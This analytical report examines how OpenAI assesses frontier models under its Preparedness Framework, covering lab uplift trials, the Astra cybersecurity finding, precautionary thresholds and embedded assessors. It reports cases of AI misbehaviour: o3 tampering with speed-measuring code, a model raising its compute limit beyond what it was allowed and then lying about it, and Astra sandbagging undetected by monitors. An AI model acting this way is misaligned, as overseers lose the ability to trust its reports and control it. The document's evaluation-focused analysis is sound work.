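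Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such studies should aim for statistical significance, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. In an earlier version of their study, for example, a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. o1 didn't seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Such details help developers understand how a model helps or fails to help. But the SAG can't tell from them how large the effect is, which matters because the High threshold depends on whether the help is "meaningful".

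The choice of task also limits what such a study can show. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise the model can do little to improve the results. The task they used turned out to be too easy, although this is hard to judge because experts helped participants who were stuck. The task must also be safe for beginners and resemble something a real attacker would do, and those aims conflict. The researchers suggest making a safe task harder, for example with a time limit, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples.

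These studies take months to plan and run, and models change in the meantime. The paper is dated 15 December 2025, eight months after OpenAI released o3, so even a decisive result for o1 would have been weak evidence about the models then in use.

OpenAI mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" in the system cards for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6, but gives no results from them. It has kept the precautionary High designation for two generations of models while the kind of evidence that could confirm it or justify removing it is still to come.

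### OpenAI's laboratory experiment with GPT-5

In a different kind of laboratory experiment, the model designs the work and scientists carry it out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes one such experiment, run with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 designed changes intended to improve a common method of molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy them. The partners chose a harmless system with a clear measure of success, the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA.

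The main part of the experiment had five rounds. In each, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction, scientists tested them, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave the model no advice. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which the scientists tested in a single round.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method. Most of this gain came from concentrating the bacterial cells before adding the DNA, a simple change in handling that increased the yield 36-fold. GPT-5's more original idea was to add two proteins that help matching ends of DNA pair up, which increased the yield 2.6-fold. To OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had used these two proteins together in a laboratory method before.

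The experiment also shows how a small study can exaggerate an effect. In the first screen, the scientists measured each of the 44 joining reactions only once. If all 44 had been equally good and the measurement errors were normally distributed, the one that looked best would, on average, have appeared about 2.2 standard deviations better than it really was. OpenAI retested the top eight and found that many had smaller effects than before. It based the 79-fold figure on three independent repeats, which are much more reliable than the screen but still few.

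The result is harder to interpret under the Preparedness Framework, because the High threshold concerns novices and trained scientists did the laboratory work here. The experiment also had no comparison group of biologists working on the same problem without GPT-5. The 79-fold gain is relative to a standard procedure, and a good biologist with the same number of attempts might have achieved some of it.

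One part of the project is relevant to the Critical threshold, which a model can reach by controlling equipment that makes a biological threat without human help. Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, built a robot that turned written instructions into laboratory work. The robot carried out one of GPT-5's early procedures and achieved a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, close to the 2.39-fold that human scientists achieved. But it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as they did. The result is some evidence about laboratory automation, one of the bottlenecks for which OpenAI has no dedicated test.

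OpenAI says the work informs its biosecurity risk assessments under the framework. It does not call the experiment a deep dive or report what the SAG concluded from it.

### Independent assessment

Outside evaluators, who aren't responsible for releasing the model, can check whether they get the same results as OpenAI. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with third parties if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

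Evaluators need access that ordinary customers don't have. SecureBio tested unreleased versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one, and OpenAI turned off its production safety filters for the capability tests. Part of SecureBio's work overlapped with OpenAI's. SecureBio measured a score of 57.8% on its virology test, while OpenAI measured 55.78% on virology questions SecureBio had supplied. The similar scores make it less likely that either made a serious mistake in running the test.

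Outside evaluators can also assess things that are hard to score. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 a long scientific task and examined how the model went about it. According to OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5.6 system card, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. It also found important weaknesses in the model's judgment and communication. These findings help the SAG judge who would benefit, which matters because the High threshold in biology is about novices and the Critical threshold is partly about experts.

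Comparisons between models can be misleading even when an independent group makes them. One of SecureBio's tests measures how well a model can reproduce published AI tools for biology. In Astra's system card, Astra scores 83% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scores 69% on the same six tasks. In the earlier card, a version of Sol with its biological safeguards removed scored 85%. Astra therefore appears much better than Sol in the new card, but its score is no higher than Sol's in the earlier one. SecureBio may have used different tasks or a different version of Sol, but OpenAI does not explain why Sol's two scores differ.

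OpenAI also controls what evaluators can use and summarises their findings in its own publications. The assessments may still be independent in method, but the public usually has to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

### The assessment of Astra's cyber capability

OpenAI's assessment of Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented case of expert work contributing to a threshold decision. The evidence OpenAI had recently used to rule out the Critical threshold in cybersecurity for GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful comparison.

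For Sol, OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, an open-ended evaluation in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control through some of them, but it never completed a working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgment about which flaws were worth pursuing. It treated the failure as evidence that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold, but such evidence becomes outdated quickly. For example, Sol made progress with a flaw that the previous model, GPT-5.5, could only use to crash the program.

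On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and "expert assessments", so experts contributed to the precautionary decision as well as the later finding. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

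The most striking automated result was Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full credit if any attempt lets it run its own code. Astra could therefore have scored 100% while failing most of its attempts.

A more serious problem was that Astra might have learned about the flaws during training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly known one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new test set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

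The new set reduced the problem of memorization, but all 20 flaws were in one piece of software and people had already discovered them. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or novel attacks. To get evidence closer to that, OpenAI's own security experts supervised long tests against real software, and OpenAI describes two of these tests.

In both tests, Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. It could use the web and up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that work on parts of a problem. The experts only kept the work safe and checked the results.

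After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped its protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and, within 12 hours, developed an attack that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI wrote in its post of 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to do this, but the system card, published two days later, describes a complete attack that used one.

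The browser test shows why expert checking matters. An automated grader could have recorded a success after 29 hours without detecting that the target was easier than the real one. People did ask Astra to try again, but according to OpenAI, they gave it a new target and no technical help.

OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems' hacking abilities. The table shows two of Irregular's three sets of challenges together with Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which almost all of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

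| Test | Tester | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Attacks on software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

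In Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. On this evidence alone, the SAG could reasonably have judged the model to be below Critical.

OpenAI does not explain how Irregular's result fits with its own. Irregular may have had a stricter idea of "fully hardened", or its targets may have been harder. Irregular also worked without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra the web and dozens of subagents. If that extra help explains the different results, Irregular's result is an example of weak elicitation.

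On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The timed parts of the two expert tests took 53 hours in total, so this kind of deep dive can be much faster than a laboratory study. It can also be more conclusive, because a working attack on the official version of a browser proves that the model can produce one, regardless of its average score.

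The published evidence less clearly satisfies the word "many" in the definition. OpenAI describes full attacks on two well-protected systems, and the other results cover a wider range of targets, but mostly easier ones. It does not report how many systems its experts tried or how often Astra failed. The company may have stronger evidence that it has not published. It withheld the names of the products, their configurations and the details of the attacks because some systems might still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the finding. If the finding was wrong, the mistake was at least a cautious one, since it would have led OpenAI to protect the model more than necessary.

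OpenAI calls this work "expert-driven assessments" in its September post and "expert-led assessments" in the system card. It does not use the term "deep dive" or say whether the SAG requested the work. The work matches version 2's definition of a deep dive in substance, because it gave further evidence on whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

A negative result from the same tests would have been harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told Astra to evade monitoring, and it does not claim that Astra held back in the capability tests. Deliberate underperformance can't explain a working attack, so it doesn't weaken the Critical finding in cybersecurity. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI found Astra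 below Critical because its scores were low.

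## How has OpenAI used the two tiers since April 2025?

In April 2025, at its first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three Tracked Categories. In July 2025, it began treating new models as if they had crossed a threshold, usually because it could not rule that out. The table shows its main findings on biology and cybersecurity, with the evidence or reasoning behind each.

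| Launch | Finding | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High in every category | Scalable evaluations, with separate outside assessments of hacking, autonomy and deception |
| ChatGPT agent (carries out tasks on a computer), July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | No definitive evidence of a crossing, but OpenAI could not rule it out |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | The same reasoning |
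| GPT-5.3-Codex (writes software), February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | The same reasoning, applied to hacking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | High in biology, as a precaution; below Critical in cybersecurity | Searches for software flaws that lasted days but produced no complete attack; SecureBio's assessment in biology |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High in biology, as a precaution; Critical in cybersecurity | Attacks on real software under expert supervision; tests by Irregular and SecureBio |
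| GPT-6 Cyber (finds and exploits security flaws), November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with the model in Firefox and Linux |

This record does not make clear how often the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has asked for a deep dive. OpenAI often reports outside assessments, but these may be a routine part of a launch rather than a response to doubts about the automated scores. Even for Astra, where the expert work clearly affected the finding, OpenAI has not said whether the SAG requested it.

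### Outside work on o3 and o4-mini

The same uncertainty applies to the first launch. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says the SAG based its finding on the results of its Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI describes the outside assessments in a different chapter, along with tests of bias and refusals.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, spent 15 days testing earlier versions of the two models. It estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, which was more than METR had projected from past trends. o3 also cheated in about 1% of its attempts. One task was to make a piece of software run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs o3 tampered with the code that measured the speed. METR did not think the results indicated a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that outsiders can give only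 limited assurances by testing a finished model.

Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 and o4-mini 36 hacking challenges. Each model solved 23. o3 did better on the easy challenges and o4-mini on the medium ones, and neither solved any of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This agrees with one of OpenAI's own tests, in which neither model could break into a simulated online shop unless it received part of the solution code.

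Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that the models sometimes misled the people using them. In one test, a model had a limit of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Deception isn't a Tracked Category, so this result could not have put the models over a threshold, but it does affect how much to trust a model's behaviour in tests.

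Outside evidence is most limited in biology, where OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of the High capability threshold. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute had early access for biological tests, but OpenAI reports only the subjects they covered and not their findings. Readers can't tell whether a deep dive took place in biology, where it would have been most useful.

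### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not publish a system card for it. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, when it announced version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release" and named six systems for which it had already done so.

Version 2's testing rule for new models also uses the word "frontier", so OpenAI can exempt a model from both the compulsory tests and the promise to publish by deciding that it is not at the frontier. The six named systems don't make the boundary much clearer. They include o3-mini, a small model, and Operator, a web-browsing agent, so OpenAI had published findings for systems that were notable for something other than their size.

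OpenAI may have run the tests on GPT-4.1 without publishing a system card, and the model was probably below High. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, and the SAG found that o3 had not reached High. If o3 was at least as capable as GPT-4.1 in all three Tracked Categories, GPT-4.1 was below High too. That argument may well be right, but others could check it only if OpenAI had published it with at least a few scores.

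### When precaution can replace a deep dive

ChatGPT agent came out three months after o3. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice with a biological weapon, but treated it as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes this practice as acting "out of an abundance of caution".

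A precautionary designation makes sense when safeguards cost less than finding out whether they are necessary. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *S* is the cost of the safeguards, and *D* is the cost of a deep dive, including the delay to the release. Suppose also that the deep dive always gives the right answer and that OpenAI doesn't release the model in the meantime. If OpenAI protects the model straight away, it pays *S*. If it investigates first, it pays *D*, and then *S* only if the model turns out to be over the threshold, for an expected total of *D* + *pS*. Precaution is cheaper when

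*S* < *D* + *pS*, or equivalently (1 − *p*)*S* < *D*

The left side of the second inequality is the expected waste on safeguards that the model didn't need. For example, suppose the model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and a deep dive costs 3 units. If the safeguards cost 4 units, the expected waste is 2, so OpenAI should skip the deep dive. If they cost 40 units, the expected waste is 20, so OpenAI should run it.

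This explains much of what OpenAI has done in biology. A laboratory study with novices takes months and may be out of date by the time it ends, but safeguards can often be reused for the next model. Once OpenAI had built them for ChatGPT agent, protecting GPT-5 presumably cost much less, while a new laboratory study would have cost about as much as the first. Deep dives are also sometimes wrong in practice, which strengthens the case for precaution when safeguards are affordable.

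The calculation leaves out that a deep dive can also estimate how dangerous a model is. OpenAI has given ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra the same label in biology, High as a precaution. That label fits a model slightly below High as well as one far above it, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much the danger grew over those 14 months. OpenAI's tests for Critical put some limit on how far above High a model could be, but only for the abilities they measure.

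That gap matters because version 2 requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and whether it has done so depends on the size of the risk. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests might be enough for a model that saves a novice a few weeks of reading, but not for one that can guide them through most of the work. Giving both models the same protection could therefore be a mistake, even if OpenAI is right that both need it.

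Treating a model as High as a precaution also weakens OpenAI's incentive to find out whether it meets the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, a deep dive on that question can only support keeping them or justify relaxing them. If the designation is wrong, relaxing them would help legitimate scientists, whose work is also obstructed by biology filters. But OpenAI would pay for the study, and the benefit would go largely to people outside the company.

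### Precaution at the Critical threshold

Safeguards are much more burdensome at Critical. In version 2, OpenAI requires them during development, so it can't avoid them by keeping the model internal, and it must halt development until it has written the missing Critical standard. *S* in the inequality could include weeks or months of lost work on the company's most valuable model.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company presented its response as the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. The two cases are only partly alike, because the precautionary designation in biology has lasted through several models, while OpenAI called its Astra assessment preliminary, kept testing, and reached a firm finding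 25 days later. The inequality would predict this difference, since more burdensome safeguards justify more effort to find out whether they are needed.

It's less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt development. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. If those requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard, OpenAI followed the rule by writing the standard quickly. Otherwise, it should have stopped all further development. Under Version 2, OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it could in practice end a halt by deciding that its latest measures were good enough.

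OpenAI's new safety measures delayed work and used compute. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and Anews reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common industry standards.

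A company that faces such costs has a strong motive to conclude that it can rule out Critical. OpenAI didn't do so with Astra, which counts in its favour, but the evidence for Astra's hacking ability was unusually strong. A model that scored just below the indicative thresholds for Critical in biology would be a harder test of the policy, because there would be no working attack to prove the capability and OpenAI could lose a great deal by being cautious.

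Version 2 also makes an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which the beta's limit on releases would have ruled out. Competition can therefore give OpenAI more to lose by delaying a release, and it can also weaken the case for delay under the framework itself.

OpenAI has released models despite a Critical finding once it considered the safeguards adequate. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. The broadcaster CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model had also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux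 operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

These figures are strong evidence of ability, but they don't exactly match the Critical definition because they cover two software projects and researchers took part in the work. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical two months earlier, so it would have needed a good reason to rate a specialised hacking model of the same generation lower.

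Precaution at Critical therefore worked for Astra as an emergency measure that lasted long enough for a fast deep dive. It would be much harder to sustain in biology, where gathering the evidence might take a year. A company can restrict a model's use for that long, but it is hard to imagine one suspending development of its main model for a year over an unconfirmed danger.

### The dispute over testing time

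The Astra assessment was quick by the standards of laboratory research, but critics have worried since 2025 that OpenAI allows too little time for tests in general. Johannes Heidecke replied in The Decoder to reports of shortened safety reviews, saying that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance", but this addresses only part of the concern.

Automation can greatly shorten the scalable evaluations. A computer can run a thousand questions overnight, and OpenAI can start long before a launch, as it did with o3 and o4-mini. But automation can't do much to shorten a study in which beginners grow bacteria, or the time an outside hacker needs to become familiar with a new model. So a drop in total testing time doesn't show whether computers have taken over work that people used to do or OpenAI has left out the slow work.

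METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini, one of the few published figures for testing time. That was long enough to produce a useful estimate of the models' abilities and to notice the cheating. But METR tested earlier versions of the models, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. METR also suggested that robust assurances might require tests during development, tests for deliberate underperformance, and allowances for abilities that testers had failed to draw out. Those suggestions mostly call for different access and tests, which a few more days at the end would not provide.

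OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing a short timeline with each system card showing when the scalable evaluations began, when outside experts received the model, which version they tested, and how long they had before the release decision. Outsiders could then see whether OpenAI used the time saved by automation to give experts longer or to release the model earlier.

### The Preparedness team

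How OpenAI organises its staff also affects both tiers. Constantin's article relied on the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. She added the company's denial the next day and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing.

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular areas, with separate leaders for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the Preparedness team still exists because these leaders, and one for AI self-improvement, report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether specialists who share a manager count as a team.

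Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. That could weaken the scalable evaluations, which benefit from common rules about how hard to push a model, how to count refusals and where to set the indicative thresholds. Jain could impose such rules across the groups, and the SAG still reviews the results for all three categories. The new structure might improve deep dives, because a biologist who works closely with other biology specialists is well placed to design a laboratory study. The risk is that each leader becomes responsible for both building a capability and reporting that it has become too dangerous. OpenAI has not published enough about the new roles to show whether that has happened.

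### Stage reviews and safety cases

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began adding checks that don't depend on a planned release, including the safety reviews between research, internal use and external deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it evaluates the model and the safeguards at each stage, and that the SAG "may" review its decisions, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

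The stage reviews partly fill the gap left by version 2's focus on deployment. A scalable evaluation under version 2 measures what a model can do, while a stage review assesses whether the safeguards are adequate for a model with that ability and that much access. During research, for example, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment. If they fail, OpenAI learns something about its containment, though the models' dangerous abilities haven't changed.

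OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay did not require a finding that the model had crossed a new capability threshold.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are comprehensive, structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. They come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are elsewhere, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability. By 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, so either it had made rapid progress or it was using the term for documents that didn't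 yet meet its own ideal.

Under version 2, low scores on the scalable evaluations can be enough for the SAG to recommend no further action. For a good safety case, OpenAI would also have to explain why the test measures the right ability, why the testers drew out most of what the model can do, and what protects people if the score is wrong. A deep dive could supply much of that evidence.

OpenAI's early guidelines focus on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. A case based on these guidelines could support continued training without establishing whether the model has become capable enough to help a novice make a weapon.

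### What the embedded assessors examine

The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 have a similar emphasis. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was time to fix problems before publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

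| Assessor | Subject | Length or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed |
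| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour after training | Six weeks |

None of the four is assigned to determine whether a model has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes research on whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when employees use the models, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, the kind of cheating METR saw in o3.

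Some of this work could still affect capability findings. If Apollo Research found that models were deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI would have to doubt the low scores it used to place Astra below Critical in biology. If Apollo found no such behaviour, the scores would be somewhat more credible, although testers could still have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

Capability assessments by outsiders are part of an older programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. SecureBio's and Irregular's tests of Astra fit that definition. They resemble the third-party work that version 2 lists under deep dives much more than the embedded assessments do.

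Critics of the new programme have focused on how much access assessors get. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they can tell assessors about problems the assessors wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

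Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that assessors aren't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but several of the limits it describes appear in the assessors' own announcements. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

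The agreements contain some protection against a cover-up. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers may learn that something is missing but not what it is.

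The assessments also allow much more time. Six people have four months, which should make much more careful work possible than in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers on that investigation had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

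thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For the Preparedness Framework, such a check would mean looking at when the SAG asked for a deep dive, what it was told, and whether it held models to indicative thresholds fixed in advance. The nearest thing planned is a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, for which OpenAI intends to share information on how its alignment evaluations inform decisions about releasing models.

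## What can automated tests miss between deep dives?

An automated test's score can be misleading from the start if the test measures the wrong thing, contains mistakes or doesn't draw out the model's best performance. An accurate score can also go out of date when someone gives the model better tools, trains it further or lets it work for longer.

These failures matter most when they change the finding. The result can be a missed crossing, where OpenAI judges a model to be below a capability threshold it has reached, or a false alarm, where OpenAI judges a model to have reached a threshold it has not. False alarms are easier to correct, because a score above its indicative threshold draws attention and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can order a deep dive. A score that is too low is reassuring, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework allows the SAG to take no further action.

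### High test scores, little help in the laboratory

OpenAI uses a model's answers about laboratory work to estimate how much the model would help a novice do that work. The largest public check on that inference is Active Site's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

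For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and made them choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete three tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

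Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

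The models had looked much stronger on biology tests. The researchers had chosen the models available to the AI group, including o3 and o4-mini, for their results on tests including ProtocolQA and a virology test that OpenAI also uses. In OpenAI's tests in April 2025, o3 and o4-mini beat the average virologist at troubleshooting and, on tacit knowledge, scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates. If those scores had led OpenAI to conclude that the models gave novices meaningful help, the trial would suggest that this conclusion was a false alarm.

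It would only suggest one, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the direct comparison is compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI really multiplied a completion rate of 6.6% by 1.4, a trial would need about 1,640 people per group, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is more than 20 times as many as took part.

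The participants may also have got less out of the models than an attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, which novices would struggle to notice. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, may show what an expert could get from a model. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

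The trial also casts some doubt on OpenAI's assumption that tacit knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn tacit skills, such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, from a mentor. But more than half of the group without AI managed it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If novices can pick up some tacit knowledge from videos, a model that has this knowledge removes less of an obstacle than OpenAI assumes. OpenAI's tests could then produce false alarms, or fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold if the real obstacle is something they don't measure.

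A deep dive like this can in principle correct a misleading proxy, but this one, like the Los Alamos study, came too late to inform decisions about the models it tested. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Even during the trial, the AI group gained access to newer models, GPT-5 and later Claude Opus 4.1.

### Broken and saturated tests

Even a well-chosen test can contain bad questions. OpenAI considers tracking software engineering progress an important part of the Preparedness Framework, and the industry had long measured that progress with SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had increasingly seen the material in training, a problem that also affected ExploitBench. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as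 a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that changed OpenAI's mind. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 (27.4%) were broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The real share could be higher, because the detailed reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

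The faults can make scores too low or too high. Some tasks have hidden tests that demand details the instructions never mention, so a correct solution can fail. This understates a model's ability and could lead evaluators to miss that it has crossed a capability threshold. Other tasks check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass, which could cause a false alarm. The engineers chose inadequate checking as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

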